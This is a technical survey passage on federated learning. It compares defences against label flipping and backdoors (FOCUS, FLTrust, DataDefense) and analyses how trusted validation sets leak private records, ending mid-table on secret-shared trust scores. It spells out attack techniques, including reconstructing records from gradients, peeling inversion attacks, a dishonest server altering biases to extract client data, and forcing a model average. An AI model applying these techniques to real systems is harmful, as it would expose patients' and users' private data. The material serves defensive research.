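Chen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *FOCUS*, lower the weight of clients with poor labels instead of dropping them. Their measure of label quality checks each side's model against the other side's data:

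$$E_k = \big(\text{loss of the shared model on client } k\text{'s data}\big) + \big(\text{loss of client } k\text{'s model on the trusted set}\big).$$

The larger $E_k$ is relative to other clients' values, the less client $k$ counts in the average. Flipped labels should raise both losses, the first because the shared model's predictions won't match the labels, and the second because the client's model was trained on them. But the server can compute only the second loss. It relies on the client to report the first, and an attacker could report a low number. FOCUS is therefore better suited to careless labelling than to deliberate flips.

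### FLTrust

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) has the server train on the trusted set as a client would, and use the resulting update as a reference for the clients' updates. Each round has four steps.

**Reference update.** The server trains the current model on the trusted set with the same procedure as the clients, which gives the update $\Delta_0$.

**Trust score.** For each client, the server computes the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference, and replaces negative values with zero:

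$$s_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_k^\top \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right).$$

**Rescaling.** Each client update gets the same length as the reference:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k .$$

**Weighted mean.** The server averages the rescaled updates by trust score and applies the result with a learning rate $\alpha$:

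$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \frac{\sum_k s_k \bar\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

The rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average by sending an enormous update. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues consider more likely to come from honest clients. The number of training examples behind an update no longer affects its weight, so a hospital with ten scans can count as much as one with ten thousand. The average excludes the reference update.

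In the logistic regression example, the trusted point $(1,1)$ with label 1 gives the reference update $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose length is 0.707. The three clients' updates are as follows.

| Client's point | Recorded label | Client update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.949 | 0.949 | (0.316, 0.632) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.707 | 0.707 | (0.707, 0) |
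| (2, 1) | 0, flipped from 1 | (−1, −0.5) | −0.949 | 0 | (−0.632, −0.316) |

The combined update is about $(0.483, 0.362)$. With it, the model gives the flipped point a 79% probability of belonging to its true class, compared with 62% for plain averaging and 88% for learned sample weights. The sample weights do better here mainly because their update is a longer step.

The trust score is a client-level version of the quantity behind sample weights. With one sample and one step, $\Delta_k$ is minus the sample gradient and $\Delta_0$ is minus the validation gradient, so $\Delta_k^\top \Delta_0$ is exactly the inner product from the sample-weight formula. FLTrust divides it by the lengths of both vectors. Putting the score and the rescaling together gives each client's contribution to the sum:

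$$s_k \bar\Delta_k = \frac{\max(\Delta_k^\top \Delta_0,\, 0)}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2}\, \Delta_k .$$

Each accepted client contributes the part of the server's own update that lies along the client's direction. In the example, the two accepted clients contribute $(0.3, 0.6)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, and the server divides their sum by the total score of 1.656 to get the combined update.

Clipping negative scores is essential. Without it, the flipped client would have a weight of −0.949, which would reverse its update. The reversed update would help, but the negative score would also shrink the total that the server divides by, making the step almost four times as long. When Cao and colleagues removed the clipping in a test on handwritten digits, the error rose from 5% to 28% without an attack, and to 90% under label flipping. This kind of instability may explain the increase.

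### What a single score per client misses

If a client takes one step on several samples, its update is minus the average of their gradients, and the update's inner product with the reference is the average of the samples' inner products. Suppose 90 of a client's 100 samples have inner products of 0.5, and the other ten, which have flipped labels, have −0.5. The average is 0.4, so the client gets a positive score and each flipped sample counts as much as each correct one, whereas sample weights would have excluded the ten. With 60 flipped samples the average is −0.1, and the server discards the whole update, including what the client learned from the 40 correct samples.

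A mixed client can get a perfect trust score of 1. If one client held all three points in the table, a third of its labels would be wrong, but its update would be $(0.167, 0.167)$, which points in the same direction as the reference. Here the flipped label only shortens the update, which rescaling corrects. Usually a flip also changes the update's direction slightly, and the server cannot remove that change while keeping the rest of the update.

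An attacker can exploit this by flipping few labels, or by choosing flips that change the update as little as possible. Raj and colleagues describe an attack that averages the network's features for each class and flips labels between the two classes whose averages are closest. These flips probably change an update's direction less than random flips do.

Clients with unusual data have the opposite problem. The correctly labelled point $(-2, 1)$ from the earlier example would have a cosine of −0.316, so a client holding only that point would have no influence. A client holding $(1, -2)$ with a flipped label would get a score of 0.316.

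### How well FLTrust resisted flipped labels

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one dataset of phone sensor readings, with 100 trusted examples in total. They divided most datasets among 100 clients, of which 20% were malicious. In the non-IID tests, half of the images of each class went to one group of clients. The malicious clients relabelled all their training examples, changing class 0 to class 9, class 1 to class 8 and so on. The table gives test error in percent. The median rule needs no trusted set. For each parameter, the server takes the middle value of the clients' updates.

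| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, flips | Median, flips | FLTrust, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 14 | 21 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 21 | 45 | 18 |
| Activity from phone sensors | 3 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| Colorectal tissue images | 10 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

FLTrust had the lowest error or tied for it on every dataset, but on five of the six its lead over plain averaging was three points or less. Flipping all the labels of a fifth of the clients did little damage to the average, except on the sensor data. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using the median did more harm than the attack, apparently because the median discards honest updates that differ from the majority.

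The trusted set mattered far more when attackers crafted their updates directly. One such attack raised the CIFAR-10 error to 81% with plain averaging and to 20% with FLTrust. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack against FLTrust, assuming an attacker who knows every client's update and the server's reference. With 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error under this attack was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. On most datasets, FLTrust withstood the attack with at least 40% of clients malicious, although Cao and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

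One hundred trusted digits are far too few to train a good model. On the non-IID digits, a model trained only on the trusted set had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust under label flipping. Enlarging the trusted set from 100 to 500 digits improved results only slightly. Ren and colleagues' sample-weighting method had also needed only a small trusted set.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks, and that each client's data come from the same distribution as the trusted set. The bound also loosens with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples. For a neural network and 100 trusted examples, the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

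### Biased trusted sets

In those tests, the experimenters drew the trusted examples at random from the clients' clean data and removed them from the clients. The operator of a real server would have to ask clients for records or find a substitute. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had its employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create a set for next-word prediction. Employees probably don't write quite like other users, so such a set may be biased.

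To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 trusted examples from a single class and the rest evenly from the others. The table shows FLTrust's test error in percent under label flipping.

| Dataset | Even mix | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 4 | 4 | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 5 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 90 |
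| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 90 | 90 |
| Activity from phone sensors | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 48 |
| Colorectal tissue images | 12 | 12 | 17 | 21 | 89 |

FLTrust tolerated a trusted set with 40 examples from one class and six or seven from each of the others. When one class made up 80% of the set, leaving about two examples for each of the other nine, the CIFAR-10 model did no better than guessing, even without an attack. An attack designed against FLTrust can exploit a milder bias. On Fashion-MNIST, with 60% of the set from one class, the error was 90% under that attack, compared with 12% under label flipping.

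These tests vary how unevenly the classes appear, and classes are missing only in the last column, which leaves out nine. They don't cover a trusted set that is balanced across classes but has no fire engines among its trucks, or no scans from elderly patients. A server that picks its own examples could easily leave out such groups, because it can't see the clients' data.

### Keeping part of the original training data

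A server may already have suitable examples if it trained the model centrally before handing it to clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) studied this case in *Federated Art Chase*, a report for a summer school held in October 2026. They trained an image network on 40,000 sketches from *Quick, Draw!*, an online drawing game, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on ten classes. Ten clients with non-IID data then adapted only its last layer, 12,810 parameters, over 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 of its original training sketches, 100 per class, as the trusted set for FLTrust.

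Malicious clients relabelled all of their circles as donuts. The table shows the percentage of test circles that the final model classified as donuts, and its percentage accuracy over all classes.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles called donuts, averaging | Circles called donuts, FLTrust | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 97.64 | 97.64 |
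| 3 of 10 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 96.48 | 97.64 |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 97.68 | 97.66 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 87.92 | 88.02 |

Three attackers did more damage than five because they happened to hold most of the circles. Plain averaging was enough as long as most circles kept the right label. FLTrust helped in the one case where a minority of clients controlled most of a class, but not when every client was malicious.

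The trust scores confirm that the server can't separate good samples from bad ones within a client. No client scored zero in any round of any run. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29, since most of the malicious clients' sketches still had correct labels. With three label-flipping clients, FLTrust cut their share of the total weight from 34% to 19%. With five, their share fell only from 50% to 40%, because they had relabelled few circles and their updates were mostly sound.

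Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a backdoor, in which malicious clients add a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and label them as donuts, so that the pattern later triggers the wrong answer. With five malicious clients, the backdoor worked on 31.3% of test sketches under averaging and 4.0% under FLTrust. Its success rate under FLTrust was still rising slowly when training stopped, so the defence may only have delayed it.

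FLTrust requires the server to see each client's update separately, and the study measured what such an update reveals. For each class, the gradient of the last layer's bias is the average probability that the model gives the class minus the share of samples with that label, so it can be negative only if the client has samples of that class. From a single update on five sketches of five different classes, a server that picked the five lowest values identified four of the labels. A more elaborate rule found all five, but only when one setting was within a narrow range. Attempts to reconstruct the sketches produced typical drawings of each class rather than the client's own, with a higher pixel error than a blank page.

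When the server saw only the average of five or ten clients' updates, it recovered 75% of the labels. It would have got 80% by assuming equal numbers of all ten classes, even though no client had any examples of two of them. Averaging hid the labels from this attack, but a server that sees only the average can't compute trust scores. The attacks also assumed that each client took one plain gradient step, whereas the clients in the poisoning tests trained for a full pass over their data, which makes an update harder to decode.

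Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and none of their attackers adapted to FLTrust. The trusted sketches came from the same collection as the test sketches, which favours the defence. Keeping 1,000 sketches caused no further loss of privacy because the server already had 40,000. A group of hospitals that never pooled any scans has no such collection.

### A server set with few confirmed labels

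FLTrust's server has to check every trusted example, and it still has no protection against attacks on inputs missing from the trusted set. *A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Purohit, Das and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with DataDefense. It targets edge-case backdoors, which affect only a small, unusual group of inputs. The server collects examples of what an attacker might attempt, along with ordinary ones, and marks only a few as clean. If the server's operator expects an attacker to relabel fire engines, the operator can include pictures of fire engines without knowing which labels are wrong. The pictures can come from annotators or user feedback, so no client has to share its data.

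In each round, a small network called the detector gives every server example a score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the server treats a fixed fraction with the highest scores as poisoned. For each client's model, the server then computes the average loss on the clean examples, the average loss on the poisoned ones, and the distance from the shared model. It takes a weighted sum of the three, replaces a negative result with zero, and divides by the total over all clients to get the client's share in the combined model. The server adjusts the weights in this sum so that the combined model assigns high probability to the labels of clean examples and low probability to those of poisoned ones.

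The detector learns from the shared model. If $p$ is the probability that the shared model gives an example's recorded label, training minimises the sum over all server examples of

$$\gamma \cdot \big( \log p - \log (1-p) \big).$$

The bracket is −2.2 for $p = 0.1$, so a high $\gamma$ lowers the sum and the example counts as poisoned. The bracket is +2.2 for $p = 0.9$, and the example counts as clean. A second term in the objective makes the detector's predictions match the few labels marked as clean.

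Purohit and colleagues report that attacks succeeded at most about 15% of the time against DataDefense and at least 27% of the time against the other defences, and that as few as five server examples came close to the best result. But the method assumes that the shared model is mostly right. If a backdoor takes hold early, the model will give the backdoor's wrong labels a high probability, and the detector will tend to mark them as clean. The same confirmation bias affects validation sets built from low-loss examples, though here the few confirmed labels offer some protection. Whoever runs the server also has to anticipate the attack and estimate what fraction of the server's own examples are poisoned.

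### Can a server judge clients it needs to learn from?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that the difficulty has a more basic cause than the choice of method. Their argument covers rules that compare updates by distance and rules, such as Zeno, that measure how updates affect a model's loss or error. FLTrust seems to be a distance-based rule, since the cosine between updates of equal length depends only on the distance between them, but Raynal and Troncoso didn't test it.

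A server that could tell every harmful update from every helpful one wouldn't need clients. It could generate updates itself and keep the helpful ones until it had a good model, though this would be hopelessly slow. Perfect judgement therefore requires the knowledge the clients were supposed to provide. A server that uses a distance rule without that knowledge must accept some updates it can't be sure of, and an attacker can stay within the accepted range and make progress round by round.

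They demonstrated this on MNIST with a rule that limits how far any update can be from the participant's own, which serves as a reference much like FLTrust's. With a strict limit, honest participants learned nothing from one another in 50 rounds. Loosening the limit let them learn quickly, but it also let two attackers among 20 participants take almost complete control of the model.

The argument about loss is that the loss on a trusted set predicts the loss on new data only if the set is representative, and that a large representative set is also enough to train on. Raynal and Troncoso tested this with two existing rules for accepting updates, one of which compares the error rate with and without each update, much like Reject on Negative Impact. A participant with a random 10% of the MNIST training data accepted 32% of the harmful updates under one rule and 37% under the other. No participant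 was malicious, and an update counted as harmful if it failed the same check on the full dataset. When participants had only some of the digits, their judgement improved sharply only once they had examples of eight of the ten. A server that judged the updates had the same difficulty.

Non-IID data make the conflict worse because the most useful updates come from clients whose data the server lacks, so the server has no examples to test them on.

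A defence can still be useful without the certainty that the theorems concern. Cao and colleagues' server had 100 trusted digits. A model trained on those alone had 21% error, but using them to judge clients' updates kept the shared model at 5% error while a fifth of the clients flipped all their labels. Judging the general direction of an update is easier than solving the task, at least when the flips are crude and the trusted set has every class. The server in the *Quick, Draw!* study, by contrast, had plenty of trusted examples and judged its clients well, but its model was already 97.5% accurate. Without attackers, 50 rounds of federated training raised accuracy on the clients' own training sketches by only about one percentage point.

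## What the trusted set exposes, and to whom

FLTrust needed only 100 trusted examples, but the people who gave up those records lose some privacy. Everyone else loses some too, because the server has to see every client's update. Both losses depend on how the training is arranged.

| Arrangement | Who holds the trusted set | Who sees what | What they can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server collects user records | Server | The operator and the label checkers see the records | Everything in them |
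| Participants pool examples or receive a shared set | Every participant | Each participant sees the others' records | Everything in them, plus what the defence will test |
| The server sends out a validation gradient or a model trained on the set | Server | Clients see the gradient or the model | Whole records if the gradient covers few of them; otherwise, often, whether a known record is in the set |
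| The server inspects each client update | Server | The server sees every update separately | Training records and labels of the client |
| Clients report losses or sample weights | Server or clients | The server sees one number per training example | Whether a known record is in the client's data, and which of its labels look wrong |

### Collecting and pooling records

Whoever runs a server that collects user records can read them without mounting an attack. The people who supply the records give up their privacy mostly for the benefit of others. Removing names offers limited protection, because a rare condition or a typed message may still identify the person.

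Pooling spreads the same records further. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) is the precedent. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave all clients a small shared dataset to mix into their own training data, to correct for differences between clients rather than wrong labels. They reported that sharing 5% of the data raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 30%. Sharing photographs of trucks exposes nobody's private information, but if 20 hospitals pooled real scans, each record would gain 19 new holders, and a hospital that left the group would keep its copies. A malicious participant would also see the trusted examples, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker did.

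### Reading a record off a gradient

The server can keep the trusted set and send clients only the validation gradient, which they use to weight their own samples. If the set is small, however, clients may be able to reconstruct its records from that gradient.

Take the earlier logistic regression model and add a bias term $b$, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-(\theta^\top x + b)})$. For one record $x$ with label $y$, the two parts of the gradient are

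$$\nabla_\theta \ell = (p-y)\,x, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = p - y .$$

The second part is the factor that multiplies $x$ in the first, so dividing one by the other leaves the record. With all parameters at zero, the trusted point $(1,1)$ with label 1 has a weight gradient of $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.5$:

$$\frac{(-0.5,\,-0.5)}{-0.5} = (1,\,1).$$

The client also learns the label, because $p-y$ is negative only when $y=1$. It doesn't need to know $p$, and the division works at any stage of training as long as $p \neq y$.

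With several records, the same division gives

$$\frac{\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i (p_i-y_i)},$$

a mixture of all of them. Add a second trusted record, $(3,0)$ with label 1, and the result is $(2, 0.5)$, halfway between the two. Add a third, $(2,2)$ with label 0, and it becomes $(2,-1)$, although no record has a negative value. The mixture can fall outside the range of the data because records with different labels enter with opposite signs. A client that receives an average over 100 records gets one such mixture, and many different sets of 100 records would produce the same one.

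Averaging protects a record less when the client knows some of the others. Suppose two hospitals each supplied one of the first two trusted records. The average gradient is $(-1,-0.25)$ for the weights and $-0.5$ for the bias. The hospital that supplied $(3,0)$ can double both and subtract its own record's share, $(-1.5,0)$ and $-0.5$. That leaves $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and $-0.5$, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient again gives $(1,1)$, the other hospital's record.

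### How many records come back

An attacker can do many such divisions with one gradient from a neural network. If the network's first layer has 1,000 neurons and the inputs are small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the first layer's gradient contains about three million numbers. A batch of 100 such photographs has only about 300,000 unknown pixel values.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack on networks in which each first-layer neuron outputs zero for many inputs. Those inputs contribute nothing to the neuron's gradient. If a neuron responds to only one image in the batch, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that image exactly. The attack then subtracts that image's contribution from the other neurons' gradients, which can reveal more images.

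1. Divide the two gradients for every neuron, which gives up to 1,000 candidate images.
2. For each candidate, calculate the bias gradient that it would have produced under every possible label. A real image matches the observed gradient under its true label, while a mixture matches under none.
3. Subtract the contribution of every confirmed image from the gradient.
4. Repeat, since some neurons that responded to two images now have only one left.

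The table gives the percentage of images or sensor records that the attack recovered from a single gradient when the attacker only observed an untampered network.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
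| Activity from phone sensors | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The paper's conclusion reports 94–100% recovery at batch sizes up to 128, but this holds for only two of these datasets. A trusted set of 100 examples is still small enough for the attack to be dangerous on most of them. The experiments attacked gradients that clients send to a server, but the calculation is the same when a client receives the gradient of the server's trusted set.

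The attack first recovers the images least like the rest of the batch, because they activate neurons that the other images don't. In one batch of 256, it recovered 61 images and then stalled, and unusual images were strongly represented among those recovered. In a hospital's trusted set, the patients with the rarest conditions would probably be the most exposed.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the networks had two layers and random starting parameters, and each gradient came from a single training step. The paper leaves convolutional first layers, which most image networks have, and updates computed over several steps for future work. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) notes that several local steps help privacy because the server sees only the first and last state of the model. But a client that receives a fresh validation gradient every round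 collects new information about the same records each time.

Other attacks search for inputs whose gradient resembles the observed one, rather than solving for the images. They work on more kinds of network but give approximate pictures. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) improved such an attack for the case where clients train only a small set of parameters added to a vision transformer, a common type of image network. At a batch size of four, similarity to the originals rose from 0.126 to 0.628, where 1 means identical. The gains were smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32 because the images blurred into one another. *CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks at a batch size of one, which is the best case for the attacker, though some clients do have only one or very few examples.

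*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that search-based attacks do worse on a well-trained model, whose gradients for different examples are more alike, and on batches with many identical labels. Validation gradients sent in the first rounds are therefore probably the riskiest. A trusted set balanced across classes filters better than one dominated by a single class, but it may also be easier to reconstruct.

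For medical images, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that an earlier reconstruction result relied heavily on knowledge of how such images are structured. An attacker who knows what a chest looks like has less to recover, but may produce a convincing image that matches no real example, as happened with the reconstructed *Quick, Draw!* sketches. Text can also be reconstructed, and *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* cites an attack that recovered the exact words used to compute a gradient.

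### Membership in the trusted set

An attacker who can't reconstruct a record may still be able to find out whether a known record was used. If hospitals train only on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

A model trained on the trusted set, such as the benchmark model that Tuor and colleagues send to clients, is open to membership inference. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) tested this and several more elaborate attacks on networks, most of them trained on 10,000 examples. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the best attack was right 66% of the time on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 52% on MNIST. The most useful signal was the probability that the model gave to the correct label.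 The simplest attack beat guessing by roughly half the gap between training and test accuracy.

That gap is widest when the training set is small, as trusted sets usually are. Ren and colleagues' network reached only 46.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on 1,000 trusted images alone. If it classified all 1,000 correctly, the simplest attack would be right on every member and on 53% of non-members, or about 77% overall. A benchmark model trained on much more data would leak less about each record, but it would need a larger trusted set.

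Filtering methods usually don't train on the trusted set directly. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* tests a similar case, a regulariser that compares the network's outputs on training and validation examples. Only gradients from the training examples updated the network's parameters, and membership attacks on the validation set were ineffective. Sample weighting gives the trusted set more influence, since the validation gradient determines which training examples count.

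Even a single number can reveal a trusted record. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) constructs a case in which the chosen setting of a classifier reveals whether a few outliers were in its training data. In the earlier toy case, anyone who knows that the training readings are 10 and 20, and sees that the defender chose a penalty strength of $\gamma = 1$, can calculate that the trusted reading is $30/(2+1) = 10$. If the trusted set has hundreds of records, a single published penalty reveals very little about any one of them.

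### The closest thing to a direct measurement

No published work appears to measure how much a trusted set leaks when it is used to filter flipped labels. The nearest evidence comes from data curation, where a private set guides the choice of public training data. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked private sets that the final model never trained on.

TRAK, one of the curation methods they studied, gives each public example a score close to the inner product of its own gradient and the average gradient of the private set. This is nearly the quantity used to compute sample weights, with an adjustment like the one in influence functions. The other method scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image. The attacker knows the public data, the method and a list of candidate records, and wants to find which candidates are in the private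 set. With TRAK, a candidate contributes its share to the average gradient only if it is in the private set, so the attacker can look for the contributions that best explain the published scores.

In a test with 1,000 private CIFAR-10 images, attacks on the scores identified every member under TRAK and 98.4% under the nearest-image method, while wrongly naming 1% of non-members. In the paper's main comparison, however, attacks on TRAK did close to no better than guessing. Wahdany and colleagues explain that averaging hides individuals in large sets but not in small ones. Set size can't be the whole explanation, because in a further test with about 25,000 private images, the attack still ranked members above non-members about 94% of the time. The tests also used different types of attack.

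Hiding the scores didn't stop the leak. From the list of selected public images alone, the attacker could recover every private image that had been the nearest match for at least one public image. In a set of tissue images, however, 98.28% of the private images were not the nearest match for any of the 12.8 million public images, so they leaked nothing. Federated learning may offer less of this protection, because the data to be filtered would be other hospitals' tissue images, which would include many more close matches.

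The finished model also revealed which records were in the private set. The attacker planted examples in the public pool that the method would select only if a particular record was in the private set. Each had an odd caption that would leave a trace in the trained model. With 100 private satellite images and the nearest-image method, this attack identified up to 21.4% of members at the same 1% false alarm rate. Models trained on data selected with TRAK were even more exposed when the private set was small. Wahdany and colleagues checked separately that the captions leave a trace, then counted how often the planted examples were selected, instead of training a model for each attack. Planting examples is even easier in federated learning, because a malicious client controls its own data.

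Under the nearest-image method, removing the most vulnerable 5% of private images made the attack on the remaining ones more successful, because other private images became the nearest matches. These percentages won't carry over to a label filter, which computes its weights on a changing model and shows each client only the weights of its own samples. But they show that a record can be exposed even if no model ever trained on it.

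### What sample weights and losses give away

A client that sees the weights of its own samples can sometimes work out the validation gradient. In the logistic regression with a bias term, suppose a client holds $(1,2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$, all with label 1, and the trusted set is still the single point $(1,1)$. At zero parameters, the inner products with the validation gradient are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The client knows its own three gradients, so it can solve three equations for the three components of the validation gradient, and it gets $-0.25$ for each. The true components are $-0.5$; the client's values differ because normalising the weights removed the scale. Dividing the two feature components by the bias component cancels the scale, so $(-0.25,-0.25)/(-0.25)$ gives the trusted point, $(1,1)$.

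A system that hides the validation gradient and reveals only the weights may still reveal a trusted record, because a client may be able to calculate the gradient from the weights. This requires about as many positively weighted samples as the model has parameters, which a client of a large network won't have in one round. The client would then learn only part of the gradient, unless the server computes the weights from a small part of the network, such as its last layer.

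Clients also expose their own data when they report losses to the server. Tuor and colleagues' filter uses the benchmark model's loss on each client's samples to find a common threshold. Suppose the server's operator wants to know whether a client holds the record $(1,2)$ with label 1. Under a benchmark model with parameters $(0.7, 0.6)$ and no bias term, that record has a loss of 0.1394. If the client's list contains 0.1394, the record is probably there. Two different records can have the same loss, but a chance match becomes unlikely when losses are reported to more decimal places. The list also shows how many of the client's samples look mislabelled, which a hospital might not want to tell its competitors. Clients could instead report how many samples fall within each of several broad ranges of loss, which may be enough to set a threshold.

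### Screening updates against hiding them

When a server scores individual updates, its operator also gets access to whatever gradient inversion can recover from a client's batch. Secure aggregation would prevent both this and the scoring.

Seeing only the sum of the clients' updates gives a server no protection against a malicious client. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems*, repeat a short proof that one client can force a plain average to any value if it knows the other updates. If two honest clients send $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and an attacker wants the average to be $(-3,-3)$, it sends $(-10.5,-10)$. A server that sees all three updates would notice the attacker's immediately, but one that sees only the average can't tell which client caused it. Late in training, the attacker doesn't need to see the other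 updates, because they change little between rounds and it can estimate them from the last change in the shared model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider it an open problem to give the server security and the clients privacy at the same time.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that a passive attacker recovers nearly everything from a CIFAR-10 batch of 64 images but only 5.5% of a batch of 600. If ten clients each take one step on 60 images, the average of their gradients is the gradient on all 600. Secure aggregation shows the server only this average instead of each client's gradient, so the results suggest it would protect most of the images from a server that follows the rules.

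A server that breaks the rules can recover much more of the clients' data, and a trusted set helps it do so. In the strongest version of the attack, the server changes the first layer's bias terms before sending out the model, so that many neurons respond to only a few images. To choose good bias values, the server needs one batch of data that resembles the clients' data. The attack recovered 69% of 600 CIFAR-10 images with such a batch and 46% without it. The experiments used the dataset's test split as the batch, but a representative trusted set would work just as well. A trusted set that filters better is probably also more useful to a dishonest operator.

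Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation also leaves some membership inference possible. Cryptographic protocols are designed to check updates without revealing them, but they require extra computation.

### Volunteers and self-labelled examples

For everyday objects, the provider can avoid these privacy risks by making its own trusted set. A company could photograph 100 trucks and automobiles in an afternoon, or pay people who agree to supply examples. Nobody's private data would then be at stake, so it wouldn't matter if the gradients leaked.

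A trusted set of medical records is harder to build without exposing anyone, because a company can't produce a scan of a tumour without a patient who has one. Using public collections exposes nobody further, but they come from other scanners and populations, so they may not be representative. Asking patients for consent is a solution for common conditions but is difficult for rare ones. If one patient in five agrees, a hospital that treats ten such patients a year would need five years to collect ten cases. Those who agree may also differ from those who don't, for instance in age or severity of illness. The few volunteers with a rare disease would also have unusual records, which gradient inversion recovers first.

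For typed text, an outside expert can't supply the labels, because the correct label in next-word prediction is whatever the user actually typed next. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* says that Google's keyboard needs users' own text because public text doesn't match what people type. Volunteers can write sample messages, but people write differently when they know someone will read their messages. If they hand over real messages instead, these will mention friends, colleagues and relatives who haven't consented.

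Building the trusted set without private data works best where federated learning is least necessary, because a provider that can easily obtain representative examples this way could often collect a larger set and train centrally. The approach can still be useful where it is practical to collect 100 examples but not 50,000.

### What data minimisation requires

In the European Union, a trusted set of personal data falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Under Recital 39, which helps interpret the article, personal data should be processed only if other means could not reasonably achieve the purpose. Under Article 25, organisations must build this principle into the design of their systems.

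An operator can still use a trusted set, but should be able to explain why the filter needs real records and why it needs that many. Ren and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 100 trusted images in one test, so a set of 1,000 patients would be hard to defend without evidence that the task is different. A provider that faces only uniform label flips would have trouble defending any collection of patient records, because methods without trusted labels do well in that case. The requirement that data be "adequate" can justify a larger set, since one too small to include elderly patients may not serve its purpose at all.

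Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of scientific research with a basis in law. Under Article 7(3), people can withdraw consent at any time. A server can delete a volunteer's scan from its trusted set, but it can't easily retrieve copies from 19 other hospitals or recall validation gradients already sent to clients. Whether such a gradient is personal data probably depends on how easily someone could recover a person's record from it.

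Minimisation also weakens the protection that averaging provides. Cutting a trusted set from 1,000 records to ten avoids exposing 990 people, but individual records are much easier to recover from a gradient averaged over the remaining ten. An operator that keeps the set small therefore has more reason not to send out anything computed from it.

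## 2020 to 2026: keeping the check while hiding the data

Secure aggregation stops a server from inspecting individual updates, but FLTrust's server can score a client from a single number, the inner product of the client's update and the server's own reference update. Several protocols compute that number while keeping the update hidden. Other methods have clients test the shared model on their own data, or trace the finished model's mistakes back to the clients that caused them.

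### Computing a trust score without seeing the update

*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) computes FLTrust's scores with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal it only to someone who combines enough of them. To share a number, a client picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is that number and gives every other client the polynomial's value at a different point.

For example, suppose a client's update is $(1,2)$ and the server's reference is $(1,1)$. The client shares its two numbers with the polynomials $1+3x$ and $2+x$, and the server shares its two with $1+2x$ and $1+4x$. Three clients hold the shares.

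| Share holder | Shares of the update | Shares of the reference | Inner product of the shares |
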